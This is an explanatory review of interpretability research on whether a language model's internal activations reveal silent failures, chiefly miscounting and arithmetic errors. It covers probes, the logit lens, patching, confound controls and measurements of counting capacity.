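# Do a language model's activations show when a computation has failed?

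## Silent failures and how activations are read

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, to choose each piece. Anyone with the model's weights can record its activations as it runs. Researchers do this partly to find out whether activations reveal a failed computation when the text does not. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B to count ten repetitions of "apple", and it answered 8 in all ten runs.

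A silent failure is a wrong result that a model gives with no outward sign of trouble. Asking the model how sure it is does little to reveal the error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) collected confidence ratings for worked solutions to mathematics problems. The ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

Failures like the miscount differ from gaps in knowledge. A model that invents the date of a battle may never have learned the date, whereas the ten apples are all in the prompt. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) calls errors like the miscount procedural hallucinations. They occur when a fixed rule determines exactly one right answer from the prompt and the model outputs something else. One of the paper's tasks assigns "apple" to KEY1, inserts a few hundred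 tokens of filler, assigns "banana" to KEY2, adds more filler and then asks for KEY1. Looking up outside information cannot help. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between an output and the world that a model need not represent. In a procedural task, however, the prompt alone determines the right answer, so the model has everything it needs to compute it, and some trace of that answer may survive in the activations.

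These failures often begin as a task grows. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) defines a model's counting capacity as the sequence length up to which it returns the exact count more than half the time, and measures it for 205 models. Studies of activations cover far fewer models because they require open weights. Most of these studies' experiments use models with one to eight billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

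### The parts of a model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Google's Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so 327 becomes three tokens. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 26 of them in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each token, the model carries a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream.

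Layers contain attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between token positions. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found heads that link the digits of a worked sum to the digits of the final answer when the two match. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately, and in addition problems the late MLP blocks do much of the computation that produces the result. A circuit is the part of this network of heads and blocks that produces a particular behaviour. Circuits can be very small. Bertolazzi and colleagues needed only 100 to 900 connections, under 0.1 percent of the total, to reproduce almost exactly how four small models flag a wrong sum.

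After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion at a middle layer to see what the model would answer at that point. In the apple example, the top-ranked number was 12 before layer 14 of 16 and 8 after it.

The logit lens shows when an answer appears. Researchers test which component causes it with activation patching, which takes three runs. First, they run the model on a prompt it answers correctly and store the activations. Second, they run it on an altered prompt that it gets wrong. Third, they repeat the second run but replace one component's activations with those stored from the first. If the output moves towards the right answer, that component helps cause the right answer. When Karim and colleagues did this for the KEY1 task, late attention layers restored the right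 value and late MLP blocks corrupted it.

### Probes and their scores

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on recorded activations to recover one quantity, such as a running count. The simplest kind takes a residual-stream vector *x* and computes *ŷ* = *w*·*x* + *b*, where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. To get a probability, researchers pass the result through the logistic function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A quantity is decodable if a probe recovers it well on examples outside the probe's training set, but this does not by itself show that the model uses the quantity.

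A probe's failure does not prove that the information is missing from the activations, because it may be encoded in a form that the probe cannot detect. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to recover the first digit of the answer Gemma 2 was about to write for a three-digit sum. A linear regression did poorly at every layer, but a probe that treats digits as angles on a circle reached about 92 percent accuracy in the last layers.

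Training a probe to recover correct answers requires problems with known answers, such as sums that a script has generated and solved, but running it requires only activations. The probe can therefore be used on problems whose answers nobody knows, provided it still works on them. Sun and colleagues found such transfer between two similar tasks. Their error detectors, trained on bare sums, judged the addition steps in word problems with over 80 percent accuracy.

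The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong run above a random right one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two wrong runs get alarm scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right runs get 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't account for how common errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

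### Three signs of failure

A disagreement signal detects an error by comparing the model's answer with the correct answer, which a probe recovers from the activations. Sun and colleagues built detectors from two probes, one for the digit the model was about to write and one for the true digit, and predicted an error whenever the two differed. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong sums, most of the detectors exceeded 90 percent accuracy. A disagreement signal is especially informative because it also proposes a correction, but it works only if the right answer is still present somewhere in the model. In the KEY1 task, with 256 tokens of filler, Karim and colleagues looked only at trials in which Qwen2.5-3B had picked a wrong word from about fifty candidates. A linear probe on the last layer recovered the right word in 74 percent of those trials, compared with 2 percent expected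 from guessing.

With 512 tokens of filler, the same figure fell to 39 percent, and the model's own answers were never right. This is a weakened state, in which an internal record has lost precision or stopped following the true value. In a variant that reassigns one key several times and asks for its first value, the figure fell from 35 percent to 12. A weakened state is harder to turn into an alarm, because the probe's answer may be as wrong as the model's. A monitor would have to detect the weakening itself, for example by noticing that a running count has stopped rising while the list goes on. Whether the record looks intact also depends on which layer is probed. In six open-weight models that Dai and Fan examined beyond their counting capacity, the count stayed readable in early layers but did not reach the output.

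An error probe learns to separate wrong runs from right ones directly, without predicting the right answer. Yuan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of each solution, labeling each solution only by whether its final answer was wrong. On 200 new problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.74 for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Such a probe suits tasks whose intermediate quantities nobody can list in advance, including most open-ended reasoning. However, a high score doesn't show what the probe has detected.

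### Detecting, predicting and locating

A monitor might have to detect a wrong result when the model produces it, as with the sums above. It might have to predict, while the model is still reasoning, that the final answer will be wrong. Or it might have to locate the step that went wrong, so that the model can restart from there and keep the correct part of its work. Success at one does not imply success at the others, and the three are easy to confuse in experiments.

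Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes such a confusion in his own earlier work. His probe took in everything a model had written before its "final answer" line. By then, 56 percent of the answers to a set of logic puzzles had stated the correct conclusion, so the probe could have been detecting whether a finished answer was correct rather than making a prediction. When he restricted it to the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and to runs that had not yet stated an answer, it still reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens.

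*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can find the step where a solution goes wrong. The researchers restarted the model several times from many points along each wrong solution. They defined the failing step as the point where the restarts' success rate falls to 10% or less and stays there, which could be, for example, a sign error halfway through a sound derivation. Their correctness probe distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81, but none of their individual probes located the failing step better than a rule that ignores activations and always guesses the same fraction of the way through. The labels are noisy and come from few restarts per point, so a better probe remains possible.

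### Objections to probes, and the controls that answer them

A successful probe shows that some pattern in the activations correlates with some quantity in the test data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the reasons not to conclude more than that.

A probe may do the computation itself. Early activations still contain the numbers of a sum in some form, and a powerful enough probe could extract and add them, so its correct answer would not be evidence of the model's own result. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same type of probe to predict it, which a probe can learn to do only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent at recognising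 parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task. An MLP probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its nearly identical accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the model.

Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences, and counts and sums are properties of a whole prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore compared layers. At layer 5 their probes recovered the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but the correct result became decodable only much deeper in the model. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have been able to do it at layer 5 too. The probes may still be turning a partial, noisy result into the correct one, which is how the researchers interpret the finding.

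A probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the quantity of interest. In Venkatesh's counting experiment, a linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly, but the prompts differed only in how often the word occurred, so a probe for the length of the list would have done just as well. Experimenters can control for this by varying length independently of the count, or by subtracting whatever length can predict. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used subtraction to test a probe that predicts, from the prompt alone, whether a model's program will work. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.842 after the subtraction, while prompt length by itself gave 0.657.

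Format can mislead in the same way. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that sorted problems into three types of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they subtracted the effects of dataset, number of answer options and response length. But each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so subtracting the effects of dataset was bound to remove those of reasoning type too. The experiment therefore cannot show whether reasoning types leave a trace in the activations. A better test would keep the format the same across the classes that the probe has to separate.

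Difficulty is the hardest confound to rule out for error probes, because a detector that only recognises hard questions will often be right about wrong answers. The cleanest control compares a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. Kirin's probe gave the right attempt the better score in 74 percent of 73 such pairs. Yuan and colleagues found average error scores of 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones with Qwen2.5-3B, but the gap was smaller with Qwen2.5-14B, at 0.50 and 0.45. Another useful control is to test how well a detector does without activations. Subhnil and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78 from eleven features of the written text, close to their probe's 0.81. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adding activations improved on predictions from a question's topic and category by about three percentage points or less.

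Finally, the model may not use the information the probe recovers. Only an intervention can show whether it does. Researchers can patch the activations, delete the decodable information, or push the activations along the probe's direction (steering), then see whether behaviour changes. Steering also needs a control, because any sufficiently hard push changes something. Sahoo and colleagues compared steering along their direction with steering along 20 random directions at equal strength and found no significant difference.

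A probe can detect errors from activations even if the model doesn't use the signal, but this doesn't establish that the errors can be repaired or that the model had the right answer and failed to use it. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their error signal to improve answers and judge that all four failed. Steering gained at most four percentage points, and letting the probe choose among several solutions never beat a majority vote. On problems that the models sometimes solved, subtracting the error direction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 33 to 47 percent but did not help Qwen2.5-3B. When they blended activations from a correct solution half and half into a wrong one, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 65 percent to zero. Such a crude edit disrupts the surrounding computation, so its failure doesn't show whether the model uses the signal.

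## Counting short lists

Some open-weight models count a list of ten words correctly, and others of similar size do not. Researchers can therefore compare a successful count with a failed one on nearly identical prompts.

### How a model keeps count

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and lists of one to nine fruit names. They found the logit lens too noisy for numbers, so they built a tool called CountScope. It copies the activations of one list item into a short second prompt, which contains a placeholder word and a question about how many there are. The model's answer shows which number the copied activations encode.

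In a list of identical words, the activations at the first item encode 1, those at the second encode 2, and so on. CountScope gave the right number a probability of 1.00 for each of the first five items and 0.84 for the ninth. When the items were all different fruits, the count became less clear from the fourth item on, and the right number had a probability of 0.12 by the ninth. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the right total for such lists every time, apparently because the activations at the commas encode the count more clearly. Each comma after the first encodes the number of the item that follows it, and CountScope gave 9 a probability of 0.90 at the eighth comma.

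The model depends heavily on these commas. When the researchers replaced every comma's activations with those of the first comma, leaving the words in place, performance fell by 0.75 (on a scale of 0 to 1) for lists of identical words and by 0.97 for lists of mixed words. Deleting the commas from lists of identical words cut the accuracy of a similar-sized Llama 3 model from 94 percent to between 19 and 25 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 97 to 100 percent without them.

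In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activations of the first two items in one list with those of the last two items in a source list. If the source list has five items and the altered list has four, the third item of the altered list then carries 6 instead of 3, and the answer moves from 4 towards 7. At each item, the model seems to add one to the previous item's number rather than recount the list. The effect was strong when the question came before the list (0.90, where 1 is a complete switch) and weak when it came afterwards (0.16). Larger numbers also take more layers. The numbers 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16 of 28, which suggests a limit to how far a model can count in a single pass.

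The counter appears to restart when the kind of item changes. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, it is at 4 on the last apple, although the list has six apples and nine items in total. This may explain why, on lists with repeats, the Llama 3 model was 90 to 94 percent accurate when asked about one kind of fruit but 1 to 6 percent accurate when asked about the total.

### Ten apples in five models

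Venkatesh gave his counting prompts to two Llama-3.2 models and three Qwen2.5 models. These are their answers to three versions of the list:

| Model | Ten apples, spaces between (right: 10) | Ten apples, commas between (right: 10) | Nine apples and a banana, spaces between (right: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
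| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The ten identical runs behind each answer amount to one observation, because he always took the model's top-ranked token.

The wrong answers look more like default responses than miscounts. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 at every length Venkatesh tested from 8 to 15. It also answered 8 for ten repetitions of "cat", "the" or "X", but 10 for ten repetitions of the digit 1. Llama-3.2-3B's answer changed from 14 to 10 when he reworded the instruction as a "how many" question. He also found that attention spread about as widely over ten apples as over nine apples and a banana, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that attention collapses onto a few of the identical words.

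He then trained a linear probe at each layer to recover the count from the last token of the prompt. The standard score for such a probe is *R*², the share of the variation in the true count that its predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.2-1B, *R*² was above 0.99 at every layer.

This model's top number changes from 12 to 8 at layer 14 of 16. Venkatesh also applied the logit lens between that layer's attention heads and its MLP block. The top number there was still 12, so the MLP block introduces the 8. The right answer, 10, stayed among the top five candidates to the end but never overtook 8. In the other two failing models, an MLP block at a similar depth sets the final wrong answer, at layer 26 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. All three layers are 85 to 93 percent of the way through their networks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 appears at layer 22, is replaced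 by 10 at layer 24 and returns at layer 26.

Venkatesh's measurements on Llama-3.2-1B fit badly with his conclusion that the block overwrites a correct count. The top number on entry to layer 14 was 12 whether the list had 8, 9, 10, 12 or 15 words, so the block replaces one constant with another. The probe still recovers the count in the last layer, so the count isn't erased either.

The ablation, in which he set the block's output to zero, supports the same conclusion. For eight apples, the answer changed from the correct 8 to 7. For nine, ten and eleven it stayed at 8, and for twelve and fifteen it rose to 16. The block clearly helps produce the 8 on longer lists, but removing its output did not uncover a correct answer. The results from Llama-3.2-3B support his claim better. When he replaced the output of its layer 26 block with the block's average output on lists of different words, the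 model answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15. All of these are within one of the correct count, though 14 is also the model's usual wrong answer.

### Why the count might not reach the answer

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for cases where a probe can recover the correct count but the model does not output it. Either late layers suppress the correct answer, or the model stores the count in a form that its output stage does not use.

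Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that models encode the number of times a letter occurs in a word but suppress the right answer in their last layers. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for this count, with 1, 2 and 3 equally common as right answers. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1. Yet a linear probe recovered the count from the word's last token with over 80 percent accuracy on words it had not seen in training. According to the logit lens, the second-to-last layer's MLP block in Qwen2.5-3B shifts about 4 points of probability away from the right answer, the last layer's attention heads shift 9, and its MLP block shifts 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP block accounts for nearly all of the shift, at 7.5 points. Models with seven to nine billion parameters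 showed the same pattern.

I would expect some of this pattern even without a special suppressing mechanism, because of how the researchers measured it.

They measured the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the right one, averaged over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. On such prompts, the gap has to open somewhere before the output. The probe also did worse at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and stayed below 80 percent. Some information about the count apparently never reaches that token, where late layers could suppress it.

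The other explanation concerns the output stage. A model scores each possible next token *k* by the dot product of its final residual vector *h* with a row of output weights *w*ₖ. If one more item in the list shifts *h* by a vector *c*, the score of digit *k* changes by *w*ₖ·*c*. When *w*ₖ and *c* are at right angles, this product is zero and the count doesn't affect the digit's score.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found almost exactly this in models from three families. In the main task, the model has to say how many cats a passage mentions. The cosine (0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction) between the probe's count direction and the digit rows never exceeded 0.032, no more than chance would give. A probe for the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115.

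He tested the idea on Qwen3-8B with two repairs. Retraining only the output rows for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the model had to choose among those nine digits, but accuracy was zero when it could write anything. Training a small add-on to the attention weights raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2 percent to an average of 83.1 percent. So the output rows cannot be the whole problem, and Garcia concludes that attention also fails to route the count towards the output. But he trained the add-on on counting tasks, so the model may instead have learned a new way to count. In the repaired model, the count direction in layer 2 was still at right angles to the digit rows, so a right angle that early is evidently harmless if later layers translate the count.

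Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues also found in *The Unembedding Bottleneck* that the digit weights are at right angles to the count, but they attribute the failure to the output weights alone. Correcting those weights, about 0.001 percent of all parameters, restored single-digit counting accuracy by up to 80 percent across six models. This is hard to reconcile with Garcia's result of zero in free writing. A difference in how the two studies tested their repaired models could explain the conflict, since the choice of test strongly affected Garcia's own results.

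The two explanations also make different predictions about the logit lens. If late layers overwrite a correct answer, the lens should show that answer shortly before the end and then lose it. In Garcia's tests on Qwen3-8B, the lens showed the right number in at most 41.6 percent of prompts, at layer 26, and in 38.6 percent at the last layer, so there was little for late layers to overwrite. If instead the count lies in a direction that the output weights don't use, the lens can't show it, because the lens uses those same weights. That would explain why the lens showed 12 on entry to layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B, whatever the length of the list. The lens results of Venkatesh and of Datta and colleagues would then show how the model comes to output a wrong answer, but not what happens to the count.

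One explanation may not fit every model. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven larger models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen2.5-32B counted every ten-item list of common words correctly but only 5 percent of the eleven-item ones, for which it tended to answer 12. Llama-3.1-70B mostly counted too low. All seven models found lists of random strings easier, even though these had about four times as many tokens per item, so long or fragmented input isn't the main cause. The researchers then reversed the output of a late MLP block at half strength. This fixed 20 to 25 percent of the failures on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. Across all lengths in Qwen2.5-32B, the edit corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong.

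### Count or length?

All of these explanations assume that the probes recover a count. Venkatesh's evidence for that is thin. He used 13 prompts, one for each list length from 3 to 15, and each extra apple moved the last token one position later. Even a trace of that position in the activations would give the probe a perfect score, whether or not they also encoded a count.

He infers that the count emerges as the model runs, because the probe failed on the embedding layer, before any computation. But the last token is the same in every prompt, so its embedding could not have carried a count or a length. One layer later, attention has had access to the whole prompt, so the probe could be reading either. He also found that in the middle and later layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the probe was more accurate for repeated words, which the model miscounts, than for ten different words, which it counts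 correctly. A probe for length should behave this way too, because only length varies among lists of one repeated word. A high *R*² is also not associated with correct counting. In the last layer, it was lower in the two Qwen models that count ten apples correctly (0.86 and 0.84) than in the three models that fail.

Ait Hou and colleagues used much more data, testing each model on 520 lists of varied common words. When a model's answer was wrong, their probe still recovered the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probe was nearly as accurate when the model was wrong as when it was right. It therefore works like a second counter, largely unaffected by whatever causes the model's errors. But it may be detecting only the length of the list, which would also be unaffected, because the count in these lists still equals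 the number of items.

Garcia's passages separate count from length better. He varied the number of cats, the number of other animals, the length of the passage and the spacing independently. A linear probe on the last token still predicted the right count, from 1 to 9, in 96 percent of test prompts. Length alone cannot explain that accuracy. But a similar probe, which averaged the activations at every mention of a cat, reached an *R*² of 0.977 at the first layer he recorded. The model has done so little computation by then that part of the signal is probably something simpler than a count.

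### Counting objects in images

Vision-language models, which take an image and a text question, also miscount. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues studied four of these models, with one to eight billion parameters, in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026). They used four sets of 1,170 synthetic images, each showing one to nine simple shapes, and a benchmark of real images. They trained probes on activations at the last text token to predict the true count, the model's answer, and whether that answer was wrong. Some of their error detectors compare the outputs of the first two probes, as Sun and colleagues had done for addition.

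The detectors' F1 scores combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors caught. Detectors for InternVL2-1B scored above 90 percent, but flagging every answer would score about 85, because this model was wrong on about 74 percent of the synthetic images. Detectors for the two Qwen3-VL models, which made fewer errors, scored lower.

Models also make more mistakes on images with more objects, so a probe that seems to detect errors may be detecting difficulty. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained detectors on the vision encoder, which processes the image, and concluded that these probably respond to crowded scenes instead of errors. The same could be true of the error probe on the text token. Comparing right and wrong answers to images with equal numbers of objects would help show whether it is.

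Their steering experiment gives some evidence that the count direction affects the model's answers. The probe has a direction for each answer. Shifting InternVL2-1B's activations away from the direction for the answer it gave and towards the direction for the right answer raised accuracy on one image set from about 27 to 46 percent, while random directions did not help. But the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction, so a monitor could not use this method to correct errors.

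A monitor could use their other method, which tells the model that its first answer was wrong and asks again whenever the detector raises an alarm. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 15.6 at best. In that best case, asking again about every image worked about as well (50.9 percent, against 50.2 with the detector). The detector was more useful for InternVL2-1B. On the same image set, asking again every time lowered that model's accuracy from 26.5 to 23.5 percent, while asking again only after an alarm raised it to 31.8. With a different wording of the second question, the researchers also tried asking again when the model's output probabilities showed uncertainty. This lowered accuracy on two of the four synthetic sets, while using the probe raised it on all four.

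*Counting Circuits* (2026) considers probe-based accounts of visual counting, including CountScope, unreliable because the images in such studies are very plain. It also matters whether the model or the researchers do the counting. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe to detect a black stone at each point of a board, then added up the detections themselves. Their total shows whether the model registered the stones, but not whether it counted them. The probe in *RepProbe* (2026), a study of how video models count repeated actions, avoids this problem. It is linear and uses the same final vector as the model's output stage, which is also linear apart from a normalisation step. Any count the probe recovers was therefore available to the output stage in a usable form.

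### A disagreement signal for counts

A monitor for list counting could compare the number the model writes with the rounded output of a count probe. In the data from Ait Hou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B miscounted 59 of the 520 lists. The probe had the right count for 51 of these, so the monitor would have caught at least 51 errors and raised about 14 false alarms on correct answers. If the model made only one error per hundred answers, the same rates would produce more than three false alarms for every error caught.

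Using the monitor would require knowing in advance that the prompt asks for a count, what the model should count and roughly how large the answer can be. The size matters because a probe can fail on lists longer than those in its training data. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items, and it was never right on lists of 11 to 15. Its predictions levelled off at about 10, so a monitor with this probe would raise an alarm at every correct answer above 10.

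A monitor with this information could count the items in a plain list without error, using a few lines of code. It could also have the model number the items before answering, which raised accuracy to between 97 and 100 percent in the three models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested this way. A probe is worth using only when code cannot pick out the items, as with animals in a story or objects in a photograph.

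The probe must also track the number of apples, not the length of the list. Qwen2.5-3B outputs 10 when asked to count the apples in a list of nine apples and one banana. A probe that had learned list length would also give 10, so the monitor would miss the error. Only tests on lists that mix different words can rule this out.

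## Counting past the model's limit

Many models can count a list of ten or fifteen items, but at some length their answers become mostly wrong. Dai and Fan measured this length, the counting capacity, for 205 models. They tested 91 of the models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, for a total of 296 measurements. They also compared the activations of six open-weight models below and above the limit.

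### Measuring counting capacity

The model must count a row of identical letters separated by commas, such as "a, a, a", and give the total as a single integer. The test starts with one letter and adds one each time. Only exact answers score, so guessing from a rough estimate of the row's length gains almost nothing.

The first wrong answer is a poor measure of the limit. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first mistake. Dai and Fan therefore fit the whole record with two accuracies, one below a cut and one above it. Suppose the model was right at *c*₁ of the first *k* lengths and at *c*₂ of the other *n* − *k*. With *p*₁ = *c*₁/*k* and *p*₂ = *c*₂/(*n* − *k*), the log-likelihood of a cut at *k* is

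ℓ(*k*) = *c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂).

The capacity is the *k* with the highest value, provided that *p*₁ is above one half, *p*₂ is below one half, and the value exceeds that of a single accuracy for the whole record by more than ln *n*. For example, a model that is right at 48 of the first 50 lengths and 5 of the next 50 has a value of −24.7 with a cut at 50 and −69.1 without one. The difference of 44 is greater than ln 100, which is 4.6, so the capacity would be about 50.

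That is also the median of the 256 measurements in which wrong answers set the limit. Capacities ranged from 2, for Llama-3.2-1B, the model that answered 8 for Venkatesh's ten apples, to 627, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four of them) to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window, the amount of text a model can take in, grew about 80-fold. Some newer models had lower capacities than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 counted to about 620, but Opus 4.7 counted only to about 158 and Opus 5 to at most 179.

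Accuracy drops abruptly. In ten models that Dai and Fan rescanned five times each, it typically fell from 80 to 20 percent over about 26 lengths, roughly a tenth of the capacity. Reasoning usually doesn't change the limit. Across the 77 models where they confirmed that the reasoning switch worked, the median change was zero. But repeated scans of one model can differ by 20 to 30 percent, so small differences between models mean little.

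The choice of letter and separator can matter much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted to 370 with commas between the letters and to 42 with section signs (§). Even so, 16 models ranked in mostly the same order across eleven such formats, and differences between models explained about three quarters of the variance in log capacity.

Dai and Fan looked for signs that the limit matters beyond the artificial task of counting rows of letters. Of the 66 benchmarks they screened, METR's time horizon was the most closely related to counting capacity after accounting for general capability. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The correlation was 0.74 over 24 models and remained statistically significant after correction for the number of benchmarks screened. But adding counting capacity to a general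 capability index did not clearly improve predictions of the horizon, as the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from −0.24 to 0.30.

### Wrong answers that look ordinary

Many wrong answers past the limit follow a pattern that can't be seen in a single reply. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose capacity is about 350, gave the right number in only 9 of its 56 replies past the limit, but the last digit was right in 49. Of its 47 errors, 32 were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked for the number in words, it gave "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 letters.

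The same error appeared whether the model wrote digits, words or digits separated by spaces, so it does not come from writing out the final number. This model reasons before it answers, so it may be losing the hundred there. Gemma 4 26B makes a similar but smaller error when it answers without reasoning first. Its most common error was ten too low, in 11 of 49 cases. Other models repeat a few round numbers for many different lengths.

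Of 45,287 replies, 8.6 percent broke the instruction to return one integer, mostly when the count was past the model's limit. Over half of these were blank, usually because a reasoning model had used up its output allowance, and about a third contained unrequested counting or explanation. A monitor could catch these failures without looking at activations, but it could not tell from a reply of just "197" whether the count had failed.

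### The internal count on both sides of the limit

The six open-weight models have 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they answer immediately, their capacities on the basic prompt range from 32 to 75. Dai and Fan trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt at four depths, from a quarter of the way through the network to the last layer. They trained the probes only on lengths within each model's capacity and tested them on counts left out of the training data.

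Within capacity, the probes had an *R*² of 0.94 to 0.999 at every depth. Even an *R*² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 1.4 items, because the counts from 1 to 50 have a standard deviation of about 14.4. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the probe's estimate to the nearest whole number gives the exact count only about a quarter of the time.

Dai and Fan therefore also scored the rounded readings. At the best depth, these were exactly right for 69 to 96 percent of prompts within capacity, depending on the model. The models' own answers to the same prompts, scored on the first token, were right for 31 to 84 percent. Exact readings were most common in the early layers, and their share fell by 20 to 50 percentage points between the first and last probed layers in every model. The count is still roughly readable at the last layer, which fits Sunnam and colleagues' finding that single-digit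 counts stay decodable to the end of the network.

Below the model's limit, a reading rises by about one for each added item. Above it, the early reading rises more slowly and the late reading falls. Between 1.0 and 1.2 times the limit, the reading at the first probed layer rose by 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five of the six models. In the sixth, gpt-oss-20b, it rose by only 0.06, and by 0.29 at the next probed layer. At the last layer, the reading fell in all six models, by 0.33 to 1.69 per item.

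Past the limit, probes on any layer gave the exact count at most 11 percent of the time, and the models' own answers were right more often. On the short lists of Ait Hou and colleagues, by contrast, a probe usually had the right count when the model was wrong, so a disagreement between the two could in principle be used to propose a correction. Past the limit, the probes are too rarely right to correct the model this way.

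This may be because the model's record of the count weakened, which is how Dai and Fan interpret it, or because the probes were not trained on such lengths. The second effect can be strong. A probe trained by Ait Hou and colleagues failed on every list longer than those in its training data. When they instead left out a single length between 11 and 14, the probe was right on that length more than 70 percent of the time. The activations therefore contained the information, but the first probe could not extrapolate to the longer lists.

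Some of the reduced slope Dai and Fan found in early layers could arise in the same way, because they trained their probes only on lengths the models could count reliably. Levelling off alone does not explain why the reading in late layers falls. The last layer mostly prepares the next token, so its reading may reflect the model's wrong answer, which is often too low. Probes trained on lengths from both sides of the limit would show how much of the count remains.

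In the May 2026 version of their study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan found that the linear signal in Gemma 3 27B, the model they mainly examined, disappeared at the same length at which the answers failed. They inferred that models count with a finite set of internal states, "analogous to counting on fingers", and guess once these run out. The newer data from six models support a weaker claim, that a rough signal of size survives in the early layers but does not reach the answer.

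### Which activations determine the answer

Dai and Fan tested whether the models use the count that the probes read. They edited activations in several places and checked whether the answer changed.

They first edited the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the probes had read the count. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction left the answer unchanged at almost every depth in every model, even when the push was large. In one model, an edit equivalent to twenty items covered 57 percent of the distance between two real count states and still had no effect. Replacing the whole last-layer state with one from a prompt of a different length made the model give that prompt's answer in all 20 trials per model. The probe's direction accounts for only 3 to 9 percent of the squared length of the difference between two such states.

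In five of the six models, swapping only the part of the last-layer state that lies along the output weights for the answer tokens was enough. The same was true when the models copied a stated number or looked one up. By this depth, the state holds an answer ready to output, whichever task produced it. A probe can still find a count in the same state, along a direction that doesn't affect the output, much as Garcia found in smaller models.

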